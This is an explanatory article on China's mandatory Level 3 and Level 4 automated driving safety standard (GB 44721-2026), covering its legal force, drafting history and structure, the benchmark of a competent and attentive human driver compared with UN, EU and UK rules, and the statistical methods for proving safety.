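# China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving (GB 44721-2026)

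## What the standard is, whom it binds and how it came about

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory national standard for vehicles that drive themselves under set conditions. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to cars, buses and trucks. From that date, manufacturers seeking approval for a new model with an automated driving system must show that the system meets the standard. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, reported in June, when the standard was still a draft, that models that fail cannot be approved or sold. Models that already have approval get a transition period before they must comply. Until July 2027, manufacturers have only a recommended standard from 2024, which is voluntary and covers many of the same topics.

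The standard's full title is *Intelligent and connected vehicle – Safety requirements for automated driving system*. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of the driving while switched on. Most cars that the public calls self-driving fall outside the standard because their systems don't do all of the driving.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4 on one journey

The Chinese standard GB/T 40429-2021 sorts driving automation into numbered levels. These broadly parallel the levels defined by the American engineering society SAE, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. A single trip can illustrate the levels that matter here. A commuter leaves a suburb, drives ten minutes through ordinary streets, spends half an hour on an urban expressway and finishes on crowded downtown streets.

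When the driver of a Level 2 car switches on the assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road the whole way. If a truck ahead sheds its load and the car does not react, the driver has to brake. Chinese regulators call this combined driver assistance. They do not class it as automated driving because the driver must stay continuously engaged, as Yicai's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* explained. Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) put the share of new passenger cars with such systems in 2026 at 70 percent. Level 2 has a separate mandatory standard, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

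On an expressway, a Level 3 system does all the driving once the driver switches it on. It monitors traffic, makes decisions, steers and brakes, so the driver may stop watching the road. The driver must not fall asleep or move to the back seat, however, because the system may need them to take over. As the car nears its exit, the system issues a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume driving. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it stops the car with as little risk as it can.

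In a Level 4 car the commuter could sleep. The system still works only under set conditions, perhaps within one city and not in heavy snow. When it reaches the limit of those conditions, or when something breaks, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop without needing a human to take over. A Level 4 vehicle can therefore run with nobody in the driver's seat, as robotaxis do. GB 44721-2026 does not cover Level 5, the Chinese classification's level for fully automated driving.

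A level describes a function in use, so one car can have several. The commuter's car might offer Level 3 on the expressway and Level 2 downtown, and the commuter might drive unaided on the suburban streets. Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), an English text of the 2024 standard, names the stages of such a trip. On the suburban streets the system is *inactive*. At the expressway entrance, where the driver can switch it on, it is *ready*, which is still a form of inactive. Once it controls the vehicle's motion, it is *active*. The approach to the exit is a "planned takeover event", meaning one that the system has information about in advance.

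At Level 3 and above, the system takes over the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything done moment to moment to drive. This includes watching the road, making decisions, steering, braking and accelerating, but not choosing the destination. A Level 2 function performs part of this task.

The set conditions are called the *design operating conditions*. *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, a consultation draft of Chinese guidelines on market access for automated vehicles, divides them into an operating range, the state of the vehicle, the state of the people in it and any other condition the system needs. The operating range covers roads, traffic, weather, light and the electromagnetic environment. For the commuter's Level 3 function, the conditions might be an urban expressway, no heavy rain, clean sensors and a driver belted into the driver's seat. The manufacturer sets these conditions, and narrower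 ones make a system easier to prove safe but less useful to its owner. Under the 2024 standard, the system may be active only when the conditions are met.

*Type approval* is official permission that a manufacturer must obtain for a vehicle model before selling it. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, but in China designated authorities review each new model first, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). The industry ministry will enforce the new standard through this existing approval process, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from SESEC, which advises European industry on Chinese standards.

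### Which vehicles, and with what legal force

The standard applies to vehicles of categories M and N with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported from the ministry's announcement. Category M vehicles carry passengers and category N vehicles carry goods, so the standard covers cars, buses, and light, medium and heavy trucks, according to USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle*. Examples include a family saloon with a Level 3 expressway function, a robotaxi and a driverless lorry. The standard does not cover automated parking systems, for which the ministry has been consulting on a separate mandatory standard since October 2026.

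This scope is narrower than that of the 2024 standard, though the new standard binds system makers far more tightly. The 2024 standard applies to all M and N vehicles with an automated driving system, which it defines as any system at Level 3 or above, and its scope clause makes no exception for parking.

GB stands for *guobiao*, "national standard", and the T in GB/T for *tuijian*, "recommended". The legal difference between them comes from the National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The 2017 revision is still the current text, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Under Article 2, those concerned must implement mandatory standards, while the state encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The most important rule for carmakers is in Article 25, which bars anyone from manufacturing, selling,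 importing or providing a product that does not comply with a mandatory standard. This applies equally to domestic brands and foreign brands that ship cars into China. Article 26 leaves the technical requirements for exports to the contract between the parties.

A company that breaks the rule bears civil liability under Article 36. Article 37 provides for penalties under China's laws on product quality, import and export inspection and consumer protection, but sets no fine of its own. It also requires an entry in the company's credit record and allows prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

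Article 10 of the Standardization Law also limits mandatory national standards to technical requirements that protect health, life, property, national security or the environment, or that meet basic needs of economic and social management. The standard's title changed from "General technical requirements" in the 2024 text to "Safety requirements" in the 2026 text, and the new title fits this test better. Article 21 bars recommended, industry, local and company standards from setting technical requirements below those of a mandatory standard. The mandatory requirements can change, because under Article 29 the authorities review standards at intervals that should generally not exceed five years.

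A recommended standard (GB/T) can acquire practical force when a mandatory standard relies on it. The independent laboratories that will test vehicles against GB 44721-2026 are to use three GB/T documents on track, road and simulation testing, according to the ministry's statement, which appears in translation in Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard … was officially released* (2026).

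The effect of making the standard mandatory depends on what its clauses require. Sidley, working from a machine translation of the February 2026 draft, found many words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient", with no indication of what they meant in context. Most of the few numerical criteria concerned Level 3. The firm thought that such broad requirements may leave the approving authorities considerable discretion. This objection has merit, because although a duty to act reasonably is binding, a manufacturer learns what it requires only when an official applies it, and two laboratories could apply it differently. However, the objection concerns the draft, and the ministry has since published the final text.

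The standard regulates products. Traffic law and civil law, not the standard, determine whether a person may lawfully let the car drive on a given public road and who pays after a crash.

### From recommendation to requirement

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's car industry, organised the work and gave the drafting to the national automotive standards committee, TC114, whose subcommittee for intelligent and connected vehicles, SC34, developed the text. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Standardization Administration approved and issued the standard. This follows the Standardization Law, under which the ministry responsible for a field runs the drafting, consultation and technical review, and may entrust the drafting to a technical committee.

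The starting point for the mandatory standard was GB/T 44721-2024, which *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) described as China's first comprehensive set of technical specifications for advanced self-driving systems. Its fourteen general requirements contain much of the later standard in outline. The system must perform the entire dynamic driving task while active, obey traffic rules, monitor itself for failures and cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The text also distinguishes a "severe ADS failure", which affects the driving system itself, for example its core computer, from a "severe vehicle failure", such as the loss of power or brakes. The second kind also impairs human driving, so handing control back to the driver does little to help.

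But the 2024 text is loosely worded. Four of its fourteen requirements call for "reasonable control strategies", a phrase missing from its list of definitions. Another requires the system to stop the vehicle after a collision "unless otherwise stated by the vehicle manufacturer". This wording is adequate as guidance to engineers, but as a condition for selling a car it would have let manufacturers set some of their own requirements.

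Work on a mandatory replacement began in 2025. The ministry gave industrial reasons: the technology had advanced quickly, road trials had progressed, and two Level 3 models had obtained conditional entry permits that year. Outside accounts put more weight on safety. SESEC (2026) wrote that public concern about self-driving cars had prompted the change from a voluntary standard to a mandatory one, and *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) linked it to a series of accidents, some fatal and some involving robotaxis. Sidley added that regulation had remained fragmented, with municipal authorities often setting the terms. These explanations are compatible. Once the ministry had started to admit Level 3 models to the market, it needed a common standard for later applicants, and the accidents made a voluntary one hard to defend.

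MIIT released the 62-page consultation draft on 12 February 2026, together with drafts of four unrelated vehicle standards, and took comments until 13 April. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) highlighted the provision that drew the most notice at the time, which required a Level 3 car to move out of the way of traffic and stop if its driver ignored a takeover request.

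The approval draft, which is the near-final text, followed on 16 June. This time the public had eight days to comment, from 17 to 24 June. The United Nations adopted a global regulation on automated driving systems in the same month. The Chinese drafters had referred to that regulation throughout, as SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) noted.

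The market regulator and the Standardization Administration issued the standard on 30 July, and MIIT announced it on 4 August, so news reports often give the later date. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the text's publication on 1 September. Article 17 of the Standardization Law entitles the public to read mandatory standards free of charge.

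The changes from 2024 to 2026 are easy to document, because each draft came with a list of them. LexisNexis's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) reproduced the list in the June draft, which has eighteen entries. Most record revisions to existing chapters. The entirely new matter includes:

- inspection of the manufacturer's safety procedures and of its safety case, the structured file of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough;
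- criteria for deciding when two vehicles count as the same type;
- specific requirements for Level 3 functions on highways and urban expressways, and for Level 4 functions.

The mandatory text also requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and attentive human driver. None of the fourteen general requirements of 2024 compares the system with a human driver.

The document's structure did not change between the February and June drafts. IGARR's *China* (2026), a March notice from the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research in Brussels, lists eighteen changes that the consultation draft made to the 2024 standard, and the June draft lists the same changes in the same order. The scope, effective date and comparison with a human driver also stayed the same. Sidley and SESEC found them in the consultation draft, Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory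 National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported them from the approval draft, and the ministry repeated them in August for the final version.

That stability does not necessarily extend to every speed, distance or time limit in the clauses. The ministry's summary of the final standard covers only principles and gives no such figures. A precise figure in an account from before September 2026 can therefore be taken only as a draft figure until it has been checked against the published text.

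### The parts and appendices

The ministry groups the standard's contents under four topics: how the manufacturer manages safety over a vehicle's whole life, how the system drives, how it interacts with users and what information they receive, and the inspections that verify all of this. The table uses the consultation draft's chapter numbers, as IGARR reported them, and shows where in the 2024 standard each part comes from.

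| Part | Matter | Origin in GB/T 44721-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters 1–4 | Scope, references, terms, abbreviations | Chapters 1–3; abbreviations are new |
| 5.1 | Performing the dynamic driving task | Chapters 4 and 5, section 6.3 |
| 5.2 | Interaction between system and user | Section 6.2, chapter 7 |
| 5.3 | Information for users | Chapter 8 |
| Chapter 6 | The manufacturer's safety assurance | Annex A.2 |
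| Chapter 7 | Inspection of that assurance | New |
| Chapter 8 | Inspection of the safety case | New |
| Chapter 9 | Confirmation tests | Annex B |
| Chapter 10 | Criteria for the same vehicle type | New |
| Chapter 11 | Implementation of the standard | New |
| Appendix A | Monitoring the driver's ability to take over | Section 6.1 |
| Appendix B | Level 3 on highways and urban expressways | New |
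| Appendix C | Level 4 functions | New |
| Appendix D | Contents of the safety case | Annexes A.1 and A.3–A.6 |

Chapters 7 to 9 are the largest change from the 2024 text. That version's only annex on testing was informative and consisted of a table matching technical requirements to types of test. The new chapters set out how inspectors examine the company, its documents and a sample of the vehicle's behaviour.

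The appendices vary in length and detail. Appendix D was the longest component of the February draft, and Xiao and Ge, writing in August before the final text came out, gave its length as 17 pages. Sidley found the contrast between Appendices B and C striking. Appendix B set detailed operating rules for Level 3, which has a human as backup, including speed limits that depend on how far the car can perceive and how hard it can brake. The Level 4 rules in Appendix C were much shorter and more general, even though Level 4 has no human backup.

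## The benchmark: as safe as a competent, attentive human driver

GB 44721-2026 comes closest to defining "safe enough" in its comparison with a human driver, which the 2024 standard lacks. The February draft, as Sidley translated it, requires a system's safety performance to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and attentive human driver". It also requires that the system impose no unreasonable safety risk on its users or other road users. The ministry repeated both requirements when it announced the final standard in August, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

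Sidley translates the description of the driver as "competent", while the newspaper translates it as "qualified", which could mean only that the driver holds a licence. The Chinese drafters worked from UN texts that use "competent", which favours the more demanding reading.

The two parts cover different failures. An expressway system could have half as many crashes as a careful driver but often fail to detect motorcyclists at dusk. It would pass the comparison on its total record, but motorcyclists would be safer with a person driving, and an official could fairly call that risk unreasonable. Other hazards, such as a faulty software update that reaches 100,000 cars overnight, have no human counterpart. The comparison also limits the second part, since a manufacturer can't defend a risk as reasonable on grounds of cost if an attentive driver would have avoided it.

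Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told Xiao and Ge that the benchmark would help stop carmakers from treating customers as test subjects. It can do so only if someone can tell whether a given system meets the benchmark.

### Why an attentive driver and not the average one

Crash statistics describe the average driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the UK Department for Transport's consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, gives this as the reason a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver.

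The average crash rate can be much higher than the rate for competent, attentive drivers. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers account for a tenth of all kilometres driven and crash ten times as often per kilometre as everyone else. A system that only matched the average crash rate would then crash 1.9 times as often per kilometre as a sober, attentive driver.

The choice also means that a system gains no advantage from never drinking or tiring, as it would in a comparison with the average driver. It has to see, judge and react at least as well as someone who is concentrating.

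In Britain, before publishing their joint report in January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, and some thought all three standards were too low. The commissions recommended that ministers choose and publish a standard. When the government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver, 56 percent of respondents agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

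In 2025, some respondents to a British call for evidence repeated the objection that this benchmark is too low. They pointed out that careful and competent driving is not a high standard even for people, and said machines should be capable of more. The Department for Transport replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that a stricter rule than the UN's would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. The first reply is stronger, because the length of the delay depends on how far the best systems already exceed a careful driver, which the department did not estimate.

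China requires automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver before they can enter the market. In a September 2026 industry plan, summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the government aims for systems that are substantially safer than human drivers by 2030.

### The wording in UN, EU and British law

The comparison goes back to UN Regulation 157 of 2021, which covers automated lane keeping systems, a Level 3 function for motorways. It prohibits an active system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Regulators judge which collisions are preventable using the simulated performance of "a skilled and attentive human driver", a phrase that *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes from the regulation. China's 2024 standard has the same rule about preventable collisions but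 does not specify a human driver as the benchmark for applying it.

As worded, EU law makes a weaker comparison with human driving than China's standard does. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, which need no driver while the system is on. It defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition combines the two parts of the Chinese benchmark into one test, but it does not require the manual driver to be careful. Careful driving is considered only when the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, which must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art.

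The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to frame the statement of safety principles so that authorised vehicles match or exceed the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must also aim for better road safety in Great Britain than there would be without the vehicles. Officials will use the principles when deciding whether a vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard at "equivalent", the lower of the two levels the Act allows.

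The closest match to the Chinese wording is in the UN's 2026 framework. The draft that a UN working party adopted in January already had both parts: freedom from unreasonable safety risk, and performance at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The UN vehicle forum approved the framework in June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) listed China among its supporters. The framework consists of two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* names the competent and careful driver among the framework's main requirements. Japan's transport ministry says Japan proposed the comparison with a human driver.

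The draft of UN Regulation 185, which the British consultation quotes, qualifies its requirement for this level of safety with the phrase "as a general concept". Negotiators have been working out what that means in a non-binding guidance document. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Another proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the driver as a technology-neutral comparator and does not presume that any method is better than another. It would let manufacturers combine methods, provided that they chose and interpreted their data on human drivers properly. The working party adopted the guidance in September 2026, and final adoption is due in 2027.

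A manufacturer that must show it meets the benchmark can therefore choose among methods that differ a good deal in what they can prove.

### A driver written as a computer model

The most concrete method is to simulate the driver. Regulation 157 does this for three kinds of motorway event: another car cuts in, a car ahead pulls out and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes. An engineer simulates the event with a model driver controlling the car. If the model driver avoids a crash, that crash counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. A collision in an event where the model driver also crashes does not by itself fail the system.

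The regulation offers two such models. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, they separate the accidents that a system must avoid from those that nobody could expect it to avoid. Japanese experts supplied the first model, a simple sequence of perceiving, reacting and braking.

A car is travelling at 100 km/h when another, at 60 km/h, moves into its lane. The gap closes at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. The model driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. During those 1.15 s the gap shrinks by 12.8 m. The driver then brakes at 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². Removing a speed difference *v* at a deceleration *a* shrinks the gap by a further *v*²/2*a*, which is 8.1 m here. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m to avoid a collision. Brakes also take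 time to reach full force, and if that takes 0.6 s, the required gap rises to about 24 m.

So if the other car cuts in 30 m ahead, the automated system has to avoid it. If it cuts in 15 m ahead, the model driver would hit it, so the system isn't required to avoid it.

The EU regulation has a limit for the same manoeuvre, but its figures describe a machine. It uses the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, at the moment when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. The system must avoid a crash if that time is longer than

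*v*/2β + ρ + τ/2

where *v* is the closing speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the time the system needs to start emergency braking and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. The limit applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

| Closing speed 40 km/h | UN 157 model driver | EU limit, belted occupants | EU limit, standing or unbelted occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
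| Delay before braking | 1.15 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Brake build-up | not counted | 0.3 s | 0.12 s |
| Full deceleration | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Gap needed | about 21 m | about 13 m | about 27 m |

A machine with belted occupants must cope with a gap about 8 m shorter than the model driver needs. It brakes more gently than the model driver but starts about a second earlier. The comparison is rough, because the model driver's reaction time is measured from when the risk first becomes perceptible, which may be before the other car has crossed the line. Still, it shows a weakness of the reaction-time model as a benchmark. The model sets its lowest standard for quick braking, which is what machines do best. It also leaves out much of what makes a person a good driver, such as noticing that a car in the next lane is drifting and slowing down before it moves over.

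The regulation's second model, the fuzzy safety model, partly addresses this by grading how dangerous a gap is, so the simulated driver can begin to slow gently before the situation becomes critical. As a result, the two models can classify the same crash differently, one as preventable and the other as unpreventable.

Recent research has cast doubt on both models as measures of a good driver. When researchers replay recorded near-crashes with each model in place of the human driver, the model behaves rather differently from that driver. The simulated scenarios are also a problem. To simulate thousands of cut-ins, engineers reduce each recorded one to a few parameters, such as the speeds, the gap and the time the lane change takes. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* compared the driver models' results on cut-ins and other events as recorded with their results on the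 same events in this simplified form. The effect of simplifying varied with the type of event, the driver model and the criterion for passing. A manufacturer could therefore make the benchmark easier or harder through choices that look purely technical.

A better-fitted model would solve only part of this problem. A model fitted to what drivers do reproduces the behaviour of the drivers in the sample, including careless ones, so someone still has to decide which of them are competent and careful.

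Driving examiners make that kind of decision every day, and some authorities have turned to them. Britain's driving-test and vehicle approval agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for learners so it can assess automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, and comparing the vehicle with that person across several categories of behaviour. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue for a similar approach in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*. They object that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of good driving, and they propose criteria that can score a single scenario or a vehicle's overall behaviour, both before and after approval.

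This captures more of what people mean by a good driver. In the Department for Transport's six public workshops, participants described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour and seldom in terms of statistics. But an examiner's score for smooth, considerate driving does not measure how often the vehicle will kill someone. The examiner can also assume that a learner who has lived to seventeen or eighteen has a general understanding of the world, but an hour of good driving does not show that a machine has one.

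### Counting crashes

Crash rates measure the outcome directly, as crashes, injuries or deaths per kilometre, and can be compared with the rates for human drivers. But deaths are rare, so establishing a death rate requires driving enormous distances.

Suppose a system has a true rate of *r* deaths per kilometre, and deaths occur independently. The probability of seeing none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r*, the test must be long enough that a system with a rate of *r* would have had only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *n* = 3.0/*r*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

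If attentive human drivers on some network cause five deaths per billion kilometres, a system must drive 600 million km without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. This distance is 3/*r*, where *r* is the human death rate per kilometre. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would take 60 years to cover it. One death raises the requirement to about 4.7/*r*, or roughly 950 million km.

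Those are the favourable cases. A system that is really only 20 percent safer than the benchmark will have deaths almost as often as human drivers do. Telling the two rates apart with the same confidence would typically take a distance of about 70/*r*, which in this example is 14 billion km, with about 56 deaths. If the software then changes substantially, the kilometres driven before the change may no longer count as evidence.

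Manufacturers can shorten the distance required by counting more common events, such as injuries. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, has published the largest comparison of this kind, between the crashes per mile of its cars with nobody behind the wheel and those of human drivers. According to the British consultation, the company found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It also found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

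Insurance records give similar results. A study using Waymo's data on 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population.

These are strong results, but they compare the system with human drivers as they are, including the drunk and the distracted, while the Chinese standard's benchmark is a competent, attentive driver. The gap is wide enough that this difference may not matter much. If attentive drivers had half as many serious-injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be only 30 percent of theirs. The department notes that one operator also compares its system with a model of an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted, which is closer to the Chinese benchmark.

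Other limits matter more for a Chinese regulator. The figures describe one company's cars in American cities, on the roads and in the weather where it chose to operate. They are weak evidence about another manufacturer's Level 3 system on a Chinese expressway. They are also much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 56.7 million miles (about 91 million km), the rule of three would show only that the rate was below about 33 deaths per billion kilometres, far from enough to pass in the example above.

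The main limitation of this evidence is that it comes from vehicles already in service. Waymo could collect it because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. An authority that must decide whether to approve a model before it goes on sale does not have this evidence, and nobody has it for a new manufacturer's first vehicles.

### Numerical risk targets

A regulator can set a numerical target instead of measuring the human rate and comparing against it. The EU regulation comes close to this. A footnote to its performance requirements suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The European Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

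The footnote has little legal force because its criterion "could be considered" for market introduction, and the manufacturer may use other metrics if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The figure comes from the original 2022 text, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, explains that the target is set per hour rather than per kilometre to avoid the influence of speed. However, an hourly target allows slower vehicles to cause more deaths over a given distance. One death in ten million hours is one per billion kilometres at 100 km/h, but five per billion for a shuttle that averages 20 km/h.

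Setting a target does not make safety easier to prove. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours without a death, or about eight years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running ten hours a day. According to the survey, it is hard to prove that a particular system has met any such target in each set of operating conditions. This includes the "positive risk balance", under which a system must show before launch that it does less harm than human drivers. The survey says this difficulty led the UN to the driver models of Regulation 157.

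The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target for Britain, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash risk varies between types of road, and local police data have gaps. The department also pointed out that collision figures are a lagging measure, so ministers would not know whether a vehicle met the target when deciding whether to authorise it.

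Numbers can still be useful within a larger argument. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It argues that even partly quantitative validation makes a safety case much more rigorous. A manufacturer can estimate how often low sun occurs on the roads its cars use, how often the camera then fails and how often another sensor compensates. Each estimate needs far less driving than a direct count of deaths, but the result depends on identifying every important hazard and knowing which failures tend to occur together.

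### What the Chinese standard adopts

The ministry's summary of the final standard describes the benchmark only in words and includes no driver model, maximum crash rate or numerical risk target. Sidley's account of the February draft mentions none either. On that evidence, China has not adopted any of the three methods as its official measure of a competent, attentive driver. It has followed the UN's 2026 framework, in which the manufacturer argues in its safety case that the system is safe enough and the authorities judge the argument.

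The draft took some requirements from Regulation 157, including those for Level 3 lane keeping. Those rules, and the draft's speed limits tied to perception and braking, set minimum values for particular situations. A system could satisfy all of them and still drive worse than an attentive person in situations they do not cover.

Manufacturers can probably use the other methods as evidence. A Level 3 applicant might simulate cut-ins against the Regulation 157 models, for example, and a robotaxi operator might add crash rates from its trials. The Chinese authorities will then have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, with little guidance from the wording of the benchmark.

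### The dispute over "reasonable" and "sufficient"

Sidley's main criticism of the February draft was that its undefined terms would give the approving authorities wide discretion. The firm compared the draft with US federal law, which requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and specific, so that a manufacturer can run the prescribed test and know whether it has passed. The head of the US road safety agency has said that the agency is working towards "truly objective performance requirements" for automated vehicles too.

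The draft UN regulation also sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It contains sentences such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no one could test exhaustively. In Britain, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues reported in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* that consultation across the sector had shown that the benchmark of a careful and competent driver was poorly understood and lacked a clear definition.

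The usual reply is that fixed numbers cannot cover open traffic. BSI's *CAV safety benchmarking report* (2021), from the British standards body, called driving an "infinitely variable task" even within narrow operating conditions, which makes precise metrics extremely hard to develop. It added that mathematical rules guaranteeing that a car avoids collisions miss some of what people regard as good driving. For example, a car that always kept a provably safe gap might never join a busy expressway. AAMVA (2026), the association of American licensing officials, took a similar position, supporting the UN draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

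The reply is right that no list of numbers can replace the general duty, because a manufacturer that knew the whole list could build a system to pass it and neglect everything else. But a regulator can still set numbers alongside the duty, as the EU does. Besides its general ban on unreasonable risk, the EU regulation requires a system in town or on rural roads to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at vehicle speeds of up to 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the system must cut the vehicle's impact speed by at least 20 km/h. These figures don't cover most traffic situations, but a manufacturer that misses them knows it must justify doing so. It may depart from them, as from the cut-in limit, if it documents its own measures and assumptions and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

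How well a vague rule works also depends on the type of approval system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a vague rule constrains them very little until a court or a recall clarifies what it requires. Under China's type approval, a manufacturer must first persuade the approval authority that its vehicle complies. Vague wording still makes approval less predictable, perhaps most of all for newcomers, since a well-connected applicant may find it easier to satisfy the word "sufficient".

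The criticism is therefore strongest for Level 4, where the February draft had the fewest figures. A robotaxi company had little to guide its design except the comparison with an attentive driver and its own explanation of how it meets that benchmark.

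## How the system must drive, and how far it must see

The comparison with an attentive driver sets the level of safety, and Chapter 5.1 of the standard specifies what every system must do. Appendix B adds figures for Level 3 on fast roads. The rules depend on which of four situations the car is in: normal traffic, danger, a failure, or the end of its design operating conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN framework similarly sets separate performance requirements for nominal, critical and failure situations.

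The ministry's announcement confirms that the final standard sets safety requirements for each kind of situation but doesn't list them. The details come from accounts of the February and June 2026 drafts.

### Normal traffic

In normal traffic, the main duty is that the system's driving "shall not result in a collision", in Sidley's translation of the February draft. A system that pulls out in front of a lorry breaks this rule, but one that is hit from behind by a van while waiting at a red light does not, because its driving did not cause the crash.

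The approval draft requires the system to anticipate risks in its surroundings so that it encounters fewer of them, adjust its speed to the risk, and keep a suitable distance from other road users, according to Zhang Bing's Beijing News report *自动驾驶新国标公示* (2026).

The system must also use a "reasonable control strategy" for areas that it cannot adequately sense. Suppose a car is passing a parked delivery van, and someone could step out from behind the van 12 m ahead. If the car needs half a second to start braking and then slows at 5 m/s², it can stop in time only at about 31 km/h or less. A good driver would slow down that much outside a school but perhaps not on an empty industrial road, so a single fixed speed would not suit both. The drafters kept the phrase from the 2024 standard, but it is so loose that an inspector who thinks 40 km/h is too fast past that van has little besides the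 word "reasonable" to support the objection.

The February draft also requires the system to comply with traffic law. The draft refers to the law instead of copying it out, so this one requirement covers a long list of duties, and cars will have to follow the law as it changes.

Some of those duties are much harder for a machine than stopping at a red light. Under Article 38 of the Road Traffic Safety Law now in force, road users must follow a police officer who is directing traffic, whatever the lights show. A system that classifies the officer as a pedestrian will wait for the officer to finish crossing instead of interpreting the hand signals. Article 53 requires other vehicles to give way to police cars, fire engines, ambulances and engineering rescue vehicles on urgent duty. These often approach from behind, and human drivers tend to hear the siren before they see the vehicle. A car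 without microphones has to detect the flashing lights with its rear cameras, and may notice the vehicle late.

Legal duties can also conflict. A car in a queue may have to cross a solid line or edge past a stop line to make room for an ambulance, and a system that never crosses a marking will block the road. China is preparing a separate mandatory test of compliance with traffic rules, which reached public consultation in September 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

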